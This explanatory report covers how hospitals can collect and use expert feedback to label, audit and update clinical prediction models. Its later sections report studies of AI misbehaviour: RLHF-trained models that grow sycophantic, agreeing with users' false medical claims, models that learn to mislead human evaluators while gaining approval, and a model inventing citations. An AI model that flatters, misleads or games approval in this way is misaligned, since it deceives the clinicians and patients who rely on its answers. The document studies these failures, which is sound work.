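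### Patients without an alert

Even if every nurse answered every question, feedback on alerts would reveal none of the alarm's 240 misses. They make up 2.8% of the 8,520 patients without an alert, so a review of 500 randomly chosen charts from that group should find

$$500 \times \frac{240}{8{,}520} \approx 14.$$

Scaling up from 14 misses gives an estimate of roughly 240, with a 95% confidence interval of about 130 to 400. Together with the 560 cases the alarm caught, this puts the alarm's sensitivity between 58% and 81%. That range is wide, but feedback on alerts alone can't narrow down the sensitivity at all. At ten minutes a chart, the review would take 83 hours a year, about a third of the time the Boston team spends reading override comments.

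The hospital's database already holds every death and transfer to intensive care, so a simple query would list all 240 misses under the label it chose, without human review. The query can't show whether there were warning signs in time to act, or which patients became dangerously ill on the ward and recovered without a transfer. For a label like sepsis, it would also miss undiagnosed patients. Chart review helps with these patients only if the signs are in the chart. If nobody took the measurements, the hospital needs to order random bedside checks for a few patients without alerts.

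Reviewers should not know which charts had an alert. If all 500 charts come from patients without one, reviewers will soon guess this and may read the charts less suspiciously. The hospital can mix in some charts with alerts, remove the alerts and any notes that mention them, and at first show each chart only up to the moment of prediction.

It can also find more misses by looking where they are likely. Suppose 1,500 of the patients without an alert had scores just below the threshold, and half of the 240 misses are among them. Reviewing 300 of these charts and 200 of the remaining 7,020 should find about 27 misses instead of 14. Each reviewed chart in the first group then stands for 5 patients and each in the second for about 35, so the log should record each chart's selection probability. The extra misses are useful for training, but the estimate of the total becomes slightly less precise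 because few reviews cover the larger group.

### Reviewers who have seen the output

Developers most need feedback from cases where the model is wrong and the expert is right. If the expert sees the model's output before recording her own judgment and changes her mind to match it, the database records an agreement instead of a disagreement.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often this happens. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions, saw the answers and sources of an AI system called CORA, and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. Physicians did this in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a source supported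 CORA's answer, and in 2 of the other 25. A hospital that stored only the final answers would have lost more than a third of the cases where a physician's first answer could have corrected CORA's.

Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers use different denominators. Those 17 reversals are 35% of the decisions in which the bias could cause a reversal, but 2.3% of all 736 decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's, then changed from right to wrong in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and from wrong to right in 29. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which accuracy fell in 0.6% of observations. A rate per observation depends heavily on how often the model is wrong, so even a rate of 0.6% is not evidence that pathologists resist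 bad advice.

Wrong AI output misleads experienced readers somewhat less than inexperienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, it lowered accuracy in reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, with 27 radiologists, that found larger drops. When the suggested mammogram category was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct to win the readers' trust, so the drops are probably larger than a hospital would see.

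Training people about AI is not enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included checking AI output. Those who could consult error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

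Warnings beside the output help. In a later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating for each case raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. This only partly solves the problem for collecting feedback, because three other language models produced the rating, so some of the reviewer's dependence shifts from the first model to those three.

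It is safer to record the expert's answer before showing the output, and then record any revision. The first answer can serve as an independent label, and the revision shows how much the model influenced the expert. Patients can still benefit from the model's advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Where the output has to come first, as with the alarm, the independent answers come from the blind chart review.

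### When staff resisted wrong scores

Most of those experiments used test cases, but a similar one happened by accident with real cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and a model gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. Some time after launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, so workers had seen some wrong scores.

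*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of the reports marked as mandatory, but 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because more than half of the investigated reports with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

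The tool did influence the workers, but they didn't follow it blindly. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, up from 58% of comparable reports before.

The call workers did so much better than the radiologists partly because they could hear the call and open the county's records, where the correct data were still available. They had also done the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who start after its introduction would do as well. The type of error probably matters as much. Someone who can see the correct input can easily catch a wrong one, but a radiologist checking a model's misreading has only the same mammogram to check it against. The study is therefore compatible with the experiments, and it suggests giving reviewers the original records rather than a model's summary.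 It also shows the value of logging inputs, since nobody could have identified the wrong scores without recalculating them.

### Learning when to ask

Experts have limited time, so some researchers train a model to decide when to consult them. In the usual method, learning to defer, the model either answers or hands the whole case to a person. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show how this can waste useful information. Suppose there are four possible diagnoses. Only the model has the patient's vital signs, and only the doctor has the patient's spoken history. Each source narrows the diagnoses to two, so the model and the doctor are each right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. Combining the two sources identifies the correct diagnosis every time.

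Their alternative, Learning to Ask, uses two predictors. One, $f$, sees only the patient's features $x$. The other, $g$, also gets the expert's answer $h$. With $\ell$ as the penalty for a wrong prediction $\big($for the true answer $y\big)$, the best policy is to ask when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(x,h),y)\mid x] > \tau,$$

where the hospital sets $\tau$ so that the questions stay within its budget. In other words, it should ask where the answer is likely to help most, which isn't always where the model is least certain. If an expert would cut the chance of error from 40% to 38% for one patient and from 20% to 5% for another, the question should be about the second.

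The researchers tested Learning to Ask on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. They used the physicians' answers to simulate an expert. When this expert said only whether the patient was healthy, Learning to Ask did no better than deferring. When the model instead received the share of physicians who had seen each condition, its accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with deferring. This supports asking for more than a verdict, though the shares also pool several physicians' opinions, which a single doctor could not provide.

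The gain also required frequent input from the expert. It peaked when the expert answered questions about 90% of the images, and the combination beat both the expert and the model alone only when the expert answered questions about at least 95%. A hospital whose experts can answer questions about only one patient in twenty shouldn't expect the same gain. Pugnana and colleagues also fix the form of the question in advance, and leave open how a system could prompt the expert for a verdict on one patient and a detailed description of another.

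A system like this also can't replace the random audit. It selects cases by estimating where help is worth having, so it is unlikely to request feedback on a patient it wrongly rates as safe.

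## Turning feedback into labels and labels into an update

After a year of use, the hypothetical hospital has a database of outcomes, overrides, comments and chart reviews. To train on a case, its developers need one label for that case, but the sources often contradict each other. They then have to decide how much of the model to change.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose three doctors read the same chart and judge whether the patient needed a doctor at 9:00. One says yes and two say no. A majority vote makes the label "no", which is sensible only if the three are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. The Dawid-Skene model, which dates from the late 1970s, allows for differences in reliability by giving each expert $j$ a sensitivity $s_j$ and a false positive rate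 $f_j$. If a share $p$ of the reviewed charts are true cases, the odds that the right answer is yes are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\;\times\prod_{j\text{ said yes}}\frac{s_j}{f_j}\;\times\prod_{j\text{ said no}}\frac{1-s_j}{1-f_j}.$$

Suppose the doctor who says yes is right 90% of the time and the two who say no are right 60% of the time, on both true cases and non-cases. With even prior odds ($p$ = 50%), the odds of yes are 1 × 0.9/0.1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 = 4, a probability of 80%, although the majority said no. It would take six doctors with 60% accuracy to outvote the one with 90%. If only 8% of the reviewed charts are true cases, the prior odds are lower, and the same three answers give yes a probability of 26%.

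Each expert needs two rates, one for true cases and one for non-cases, because people err in different directions. If a cautious doctor says yes to 95% of true cases and 40% of non-cases, a yes from that doctor multiplies the odds of a true case by only 2.4, while a no divides them by 12.

Nobody knows these rates at the start, since they depend on the true answers. The usual method, expectation-maximisation, begins with a guess at those answers, such as the majority answer for each chart, and calculates how often each expert agrees with it. It uses those rates in the formula to get a new probability for each chart, recalculates the rates from the new probabilities, and repeats until the numbers barely change.

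The experts must review some of the same charts, and if the answers are yes or no, there must be at least three experts. Two experts can produce four combinations of answers, which give only three independent proportions, too few to estimate the five unknowns (two rates for each expert, plus $p$). *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, so it started the calculation from 400 examples that people had labeled. The annotators can also be predictive models. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) uses the method to combine seizure detectors for newborns.

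*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene when annotators have different patterns of error, and describes an extension called GLAD that also estimates how hard each case is. With GLAD, a mistake on a hard chart lowers a doctor's estimated reliability less than a mistake on an easy one.

Developers should keep the 80% rather than round it up to a yes. They can enter the chart twice, as a yes with weight 0.8 and as a no with weight 0.2, so that doubtful labels influence the model less than firm ones.

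### Experts who share an error

The formula multiplies the experts' evidence together, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent. If three doctors who are each right 80% of the time all say yes, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the formula gives yes a probability of 98%. But if all three simply accepted the output of an alarm that is right 80% of the time, there is only one opinion, and the probability is 80%.

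Copied answers also distort the estimates of reviewers' accuracy. Suppose two doctors always repeat the alarm's output, which is right for 60% of these charts, while a third works without seeing it and is right for 90%. The two copiers are the majority on every chart, so the calculation starts with their answers as the labels. It rates them 100% accurate and the third doctor 58% accurate, because she agrees with the alarm on the 54% of charts where both are right and the 4% where both are wrong. Further rounds don't change the labels or the ratings, so the best reviewer ends up with the least influence and the labels repeat the alarm's output, including its errors.

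Adding more reviewers who have seen the output doesn't help. The hospital can use the answers reviewers gave before seeing the output, and count all the answers given afterwards as a single opinion. It can also check the estimated accuracies on charts where a later test settled the question.

### Answers that never came

Even in a planned sample, some reviewers don't reply. Say the hospital asks nurses about 200 alerts, 100 from day shifts and 100 from night shifts. The day nurses answer for 60 alerts and call 30 of them useful, while the night nurses answer for 20 and call 4 useful. The raw share of useful alerts is 34 out of 80, or 43%. To correct for the missing answers, the hospital weights each answer by one over its shift's response rate, so a day answer counts as 1.67 alerts and a night answer as 5. The weighted share is (50 + 20)/200, or 35%.

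The same weights apply when the answers become training labels. If the hospital also sampled some charts more heavily than others, it multiplies the chance that a chart was picked by the chance that its reviewer answered, and weights the chart by the inverse. For example, a chart with a one-in-five chance of being picked, from a group where half the reviewers answered, counts as ten charts.

Weighting assumes that, within each shift, answered alerts resemble unanswered ones. If nurses on both shifts ignore the form whenever they are satisfied, the 35% is still too low. Weighting also needs some answers from every group. There is nothing to scale up if the night shift gives no answers, and if it gives only two, each stands for 50 alerts. Developers often cap such weights, which brings back a little bias but keeps a few people from dominating the data.

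### When the expert and the outcome disagree

A reviewer may say that a patient needed a doctor at 9:00 even though the patient went home well. The reviewer may be wrong, or a doctor may have come and treated the patient successfully. The patient may also have been lucky, since four out of five patients with a true risk of 20% do fine. Or the recorded outcome may be narrower than the question, as when a patient becomes dangerously ill on the ward but recovers without a transfer.

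If nobody intervened and the outcome is what the hospital wants to predict, developers should train on the outcome, because luck averages out over many cases. If the outcome is too narrow, the expert's judgement is probably the better label. If treatment changed what happened, the outcome can't show who was right. The database should therefore keep the judgement, the outcome and what the staff did.

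The Allegheny County child protection model predicts a narrow outcome, whether a child will be removed from home. Hotline workers look for any risk to the child, and the agency can often reduce that risk without separating the family. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) propose training on the workers' decisions where the workers are consistent, and on the outcome everywhere else.

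Consistency is hard to measure because only one worker assesses each call. The researchers therefore train a first model to predict the workers' decisions. If the model gives a call at least a 95% chance of being investigated, workers probably agree about calls like it. But one worker might be taking all the calls of that kind, for example on night shifts. To rule this out, the method estimates how much the prediction would change if each worker's cases counted slightly more, and it discards predictions that depend on one or a few people. The remaining calls get the workers' decision as their label, and a second model trains on the mixture of decisions and outcomes. Agreement can also fill in the label for calls that workers always screen out, as it can for defendants whom every judge jails.

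De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method against a known truth by simulating 20 experts who decide which emergency patients get priority. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, but patients who were over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority, and the experts took this into account. A model trained on the outcome alone had an AUC of 0.80 for true need, compared with 0.86 for the mixture. The mixture still reached 0.86 when the experts judged the other patients so badly that a model trained only on their decisions did worse than chance. The simulation favours the method because its experts were very accurate on the patients whom the outcome missed. On the real hotline data, the method significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that removal from home doesn't capture.

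The weakness is that experts can agree and be wrong. The AUC was still 0.82 when half of the simulated experts turned away every woman, but it fell to 0.60 when all of them did, far below that of the model trained on outcomes alone. Nobody can tell from the decisions alone whether agreement reflects knowledge or prejudice. One warning sign is a large change in how often the model selects each group. When every expert turned away every woman, the gap between women's and men's selection rates changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points under the milder biases. A large change doesn't prove prejudice, though, because replacing the biased cost label that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also changed who was selected.

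After deployment, workers who can see the model's score may agree with each other only because they all follow it, so decisions made before the launch are the safer source of labels.

### The smallest update that works

Developers should prefer small updates, because every number they re-estimate from new data is another number that can be wrong. The options look like this, with rough data requirements:

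| Update | What changes | What it can repair | New data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing in the model | Faults outside it, such as a broken data feed | Enough to measure performance |
| Recalibrate | Two numbers | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Tens to hundreds of true cases |
| Refit | The weight of every feature | Features whose link to the outcome has changed | Hundreds to thousands of true cases |
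| Replace | The features, the label or the type of model | A poor label or missing information | As much as for a first model |

It is often right to leave the model unchanged. A software upgrade that moves a field can make an accurate model look broken, and retraining it on the faulty inputs would hide the fault. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, also warn that a statistically significant change in performance may be too small to matter clinically. They would rather not rely on users' complaints to detect failures, because by then users have lost trust in the model.

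For recalibration, let $p$ now be the old risk score and $p'$ the new one. Then

$$\operatorname{logit} p' = a + b\,\operatorname{logit} p, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and developers choose the $a$ and $b$ that best fit recent outcomes. Suppose better care has halved every patient's odds of deteriorating. Then $b$ is 1 and $a$ is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, and a score of 20% becomes 11%. If the model is overconfident instead, $b$ is below 1. With $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 0.5, a score of 90% becomes 75%, and a score of 10% becomes 25%.

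As long as $b$ is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't improve the AUC, but it does change who gets an alert. After recalibration halves the odds, an alert with a 10% threshold goes off only for patients whom the old version would have scored at 18% or more. The hospital sees about 67 true cases a month, enough to estimate $a$ alone to within roughly 30% in the odds.

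Refitting is necessary when particular features have changed meaning, for example because a new laboratory test has replaced an old one. It is hard to decide how much old data to include, because recent data alone may be too scarce but older data make the model less current. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five is calibrated to the middle of the period, so it is already two and a half years out of date when first used. One compromise is to estimate the feature weights from all the data and then recalibrate the overall level of risk on the most recent data.

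A model trained on a bad label has to be replaced, because recalibrating a model of medical costs only makes it predict medical costs better. Replacement is also slow. EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying from heart surgery, soon became outdated because surgical results improved quickly, but its successor arrived about 13 years after the original. The developers of QRISK, which predicts heart disease and strokes, update it every year, though.

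To choose among the options, Jenkins and colleagues suggest a "closed test" procedure that Vergouwe and colleagues devised. Developers first test whether the full refit explains recent outcomes better than the old model does, by more than chance would produce. If it doesn't, they keep the old model. If it does, they compare the refit with a version in which only $a$ has changed, and keep the simpler version unless the refit is clearly better. If it is, they repeat the comparison with a version in which both $a$ and $b$ have changed. For each comparison, they double the difference in log-likelihood, which measures how probable each model makes the observed outcomes, and check the result against a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for every additional number estimated. The procedure sometimes leads to a full refit even in small samples.

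This suits a regression with a dozen features. For a neural network with many thousands of weights, developers can instead compare the candidate updates on recent cases that none of them trained on, and choose the smallest update that does about as well as the best. If updating doesn't restore a model's performance, Davis and colleagues recommend that the analysts or a governance body review the model.

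### How new data can overwrite old skills

A neural network uses the same weights for all patients. If developers continue training it on recent cases only, the weights shift to suit those cases, and the network may perform worse on types of patients who are rare among them. This loss of performance is called catastrophic forgetting.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied updates to a model that predicts death within two weeks. Using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals, they trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated updating it from March 2019 to August 2020, which includes the first wave of COVID-19. Updates triggered by a change in the incoming data worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, and longer training caused forgetting and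 overfitting. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning the model on more and more data from community hospitals steadily worsened its results at academic hospitals.

Subasri and colleagues also tried updating the model only on patients it had flagged, or only on those it had classified correctly. Neither worked as well as updating on all patients, which is evidence against retraining an alarm only on reactions to its alerts. The researchers caution that the best settings will differ for other data and other predictions.

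The standard remedy for forgetting is to mix old cases into every round of training. Developers can also freeze most of the network and train only its last layer. In either case, they need a test set that includes the kinds of patients the model was trained on earlier, because a test on recent patients won't show whether it now does worse on those cases.

Some models update with every new patient and gradually discount older ones. At a discount of 5% a month, a three-year-old case has 16% of its original weight. Such a model reacts quickly, but as Jenkins and colleagues point out, two identical patients may get different risk estimates on different days, and each version can be tested only on the next patient. Faster updating can also strengthen a feedback loop.

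### Teaching a language model from corrections

A system built on a large language model can use a correction without changing the model's weights by storing it as an approved example or a rule and retrieving it when a similar question comes up. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the corrections, often with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They can also train it on users' preferences between answers, though this has its own problems. Three studies from 2026 test these approaches on medical documents. None of them predicts a living patient's risk, so they show how well corrections carry over to new cases, not what would happen on a ward.

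All three report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct items that a system finds and the share of its findings that are correct. A system must do well on both to get a high F1.

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes FD-SCoPE, a system that stores examples and rules. It answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records, including some about facts that the table only implies, such as which protein a drug targets. The system turns corrected answers into short programs that can derive the same kind of fact for other trials. It normally accepts a program only if the program reproduces at least 90% of the corrected values, including some that were not used to write it.

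The researchers split 1,500 questions into 299 for feedback and 1,201 for testing. They simulated the feedback by giving the system the reference answers to the 299 questions in place of an expert's corrections. The system wrote 24 programs and stored 72 approved queries, and F1 on the test questions rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. When the corrections covered only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had not just memorised answers.

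The changes varied widely across the 31 kinds of question. Ten improved by more than one percentage point and 20 hardly changed. F1 on dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%, but on 17 questions about one class of cancer drugs it fell from 100% to 5.9%, because the system applied a rule it had learned from a related kind of question. This drop resembles forgetting, although no weights changed, and is much easier to repair because an expert can read and delete the rule. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should have to approve every rule. No clinician used the system in the study, and real corrections would include mistakes and contradictions, so the gain would probably be smaller than seven points in practice.

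The other two studies used corrections from real experts. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of New York City's medical examiner. Their system picks out sentences in a report that are evidence for any of 18 features, such as an earlier overdose or injection equipment at the scene, and uses them to predict whether the death was an overdose. The sentences had no labels, so three large language models labeled them by majority vote, and the team trained a smaller model on those labels. Experts then edited the smaller model's selections, removing wrong evidence in 111 samples, adding missed evidence in 70 and merging fragments in 23.

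With these edits, F1 for finding evidence sentences rose from 0.602 to 0.684. This score does not measure how well the system predicts overdoses. The largest gains were for features whose original labels were poor. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.52 for a history of benzodiazepine use, but fell from 0.82 to 0.79 for injection equipment. The three language models had agreed least about prescription drug misuse, where F1 rose from 0 to 0.32, so disagreement between automated labelers may be a good guide to where experts should spend their time.

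The vote could probably be improved. For injection drug use, one language model found evidence in 95% of the reports where experts had recorded it and another in only 27%, yet their votes counted equally. Dawid-Skene weights are designed for voters that differ in accuracy. The test of the edits was retrospective, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain exactly how the edits were used in training, which makes the gain harder to interpret.

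In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to screen articles for a review of research on causes of death. A larger model first read 3,833 articles, explained its reasoning and decided whether to keep each one. Its decision differed from the experts' on 1,346 articles, and for each of these an expert wrote a note explaining what was wrong with the reasoning. They then trained the smaller model on the larger model's reasoning, the experts' notes and the correct decisions. The test set had 1,000 articles, of which 166 belonged in the review.

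| Training | Eligible articles found (of 166) | Ineligible articles kept |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' decisions only | 151 | 106 |
| Larger model's reasoning and decisions, no expert input | 160 | 325 |
| Reasoning, experts' decisions and 100 notes | 153 | 108 |
| Reasoning, experts' decisions and 500 notes | 160 | 137 |
| Reasoning, experts' decisions and all 1,346 notes | 160 | 119 |

With 100 notes, the model did about as well as with none. With 500, it found seven more eligible articles, and adding the remaining 846 notes didn't help it find any more. This suggests a few hundred explanations can be worth collecting, but the researchers trained each version only once, and a difference of seven articles could be partly luck. The benefit also has to justify the experts' time. Claude Sonnet-5, a general-purpose model without any fine-tuning, found 153 eligible articles and kept 117 ineligible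 ones, close to the result with 100 notes.

Most of the notes explained why an article that the larger model had kept should have been excluded, so the smaller model learned to reconsider its reasons for keeping an article. This usually helped. Among the ineligible articles, it wrongly kept 1.1% of those on which it corrected itself and 20.6% of the others. But four of its six misses were eligible articles that it excluded after reconsidering. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding feedback that confirms correct inclusions. The same applies to the hospital alarm, because a model trained only on complaints about false alerts will learn to stop raising alerts.

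## When approval from users rewards the wrong answers

Overrides are the hospital's most plentiful feedback, but treating every dismissed alert as wrong would mislabel some correct ones. Suppose that over a year staff dismiss 736 of the alarm's 920 false alerts. They also dismiss 168 of its 560 correct alerts, because they already knew about the patient or were busy with another.

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Total |
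|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 168 | 736 | 904 |
| Accepted | 392 | 184 | 576 |
| Total | 560 | 920 | 1,480 |

If developers treat every dismissal as an error by the model, they train it on labels that mark 30% of its correct alerts as wrong. If they also treat every acceptance as a success, they mark 184 false alerts as correct. Together, these mistakes make 352 of the 1,480 labels wrong, or 24%. Developers would not see this in the totals, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. By the labels, 39% of alerts are correct, while the true share is 38%.

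These mistakes do more harm than random ones would because they tend to affect the most obviously ill patients, whom staff already know about. A model that trains on those dismissals learns to give a lower score to someone with very low blood pressure, because such patients usually had a doctor at the bedside. It will give the next such patient a lower score too, even if nobody is at the bedside.

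### What a dismissal means

Clinicians sometimes dismiss alerts for reasons other than doubting their accuracy. Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, interviewed five doctors and five nurses in Chicago. The clinicians dismissed sepsis alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, but also when the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis, when the alert interrupted urgent work, and when they weren't on the patient's main team. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, and plenty of dismissals do reflect bad alerts. The clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

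Physicians are nearly always right to dismiss some kinds of alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed the records behind 382 medication alerts and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the figure is not typical of alerts in general.

The opposite happens when the model is better than its users. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and could change their minds. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they followed its advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569. Of the 1,732 times they rejected advice in these cases, the advice was correct 1,245 times, or 72%. The physicians whom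 Chanda and colleagues tested were much more willing to accept correct advice, but by the same calculation, 61 of their 92 rejections, or 66%, were of correct advice. In both experiments, a model that learned to avoid rejection would mostly have given up right answers.

Dismissals still provide evidence about whether an alert is correct. In the invented hospital, accepted alerts have a 68% chance of being correct, and dismissed alerts have a 19% chance. Developers could therefore treat the nurse as another fallible rater in the Dawid-Skene formula, but the formula doesn't account for her mistakes being concentrated among patients she already knows about. A better use of dismissals is to judge whether alerts told staff anything new. The hospital could withhold alerts for patients a doctor has seen in the last two hours, without changing the risk score.

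### Judging before the outcome

User approval is a more dangerous training signal for language models than for models that output risk scores. A nurse will like a risk score of 23% only if it is useful, but she can also like a paragraph of advice because it is clear, confident or flattering. She usually rates the advice within moments of reading it, days before anyone knows how the patient will fare. She may also have asked because she didn't know the answer, in which case she can judge the advice only by how it reads.

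Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, examined whether physicians were more satisfied with answers that had better citations. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital rated three language models' answers to 50 real clinical dilemmas, and a human researcher's answers to half of them. Satisfaction with the models' answers had only a weak and inconsistent relationship to the quality of their citations. GPT-o1 invented 65% of its citations with no apparent effect on its ratings, and OpenEvidence, which invented none, did not get higher ratings for it. The study is small and did not measure whether the advice was correct, and an answer can be right even if its references are fake. Still, a reward based on these ratings would have done little to reduce invented references.

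People can also agree on which answer is better while disagreeing on which answers contain factual errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication. Their agreement on which answer was better was almost perfect (0.943 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), but their agreement on which answers contained factual errors was only 0.486. The most experienced evaluator found errors in 56% of the chatbot's answers, while the evaluator with the second-most experience found them in 33%. All three still preferred the physicians' answers and found fewer errors in them, so preference and accuracy favored the same answers in this study.

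User approval usually has some connection with correctness. *But it sounded confident* found that people trusted inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot less than accurate advice, and that a confident tone made little difference. Problems arise when developers train a model to maximize approval, because the model can then raise its ratings through other qualities that people like.

People like agreement, and a sycophantic model provides it by endorsing a user's false beliefs. Clinical models can be swayed this way even without further training. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that a physician's wrong answer was more persuasive to a model when it came with senior authority. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested arguments for both right and wrong diagnoses, and found that models differ in how well they resist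 the wrong ones. If a model has changed its answer to suit a consultant, the consultant's thumbs-up shows only that the answer matches the consultant's opinion.

### How preferences become a reward

Developers usually train language models on approval in two steps. They first show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. From many such choices they train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, the standard Bradley-Terry formula says that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

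$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. If people choose the first answer 60% of the time, its score is higher than the second's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The score is calculated only from these choices, so it reflects correctness only as far as they do.

The second step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this process, in which the new probability of each answer is

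$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard developers optimise for the reward.

Suppose a doctor's question implies, wrongly, that a drug is safe in pregnancy. The original model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the mistake in the other 80%. Raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time. If all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The model agrees 27% of the time at a $\beta$ of 1 and 65% of the time at a $\beta$ of 5, even though the raters' preference is the same in both cases.

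Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. For each general-knowledge question in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Preference training can thus make a model more honest on most questions but less honest on a large minority, and an average over all questions could hide this.

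### Models trained for approval

The studies of doctors above show that approval is a poor guide to correctness, but none of them involved training a model on approval. Evidence about the effects of such training comes mostly from chatbots, programming tasks and simulated users.

In the clearest experiment with real evaluators, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised approval in every version of the experiment but barely improved correctness. The last two columns of the table cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

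| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

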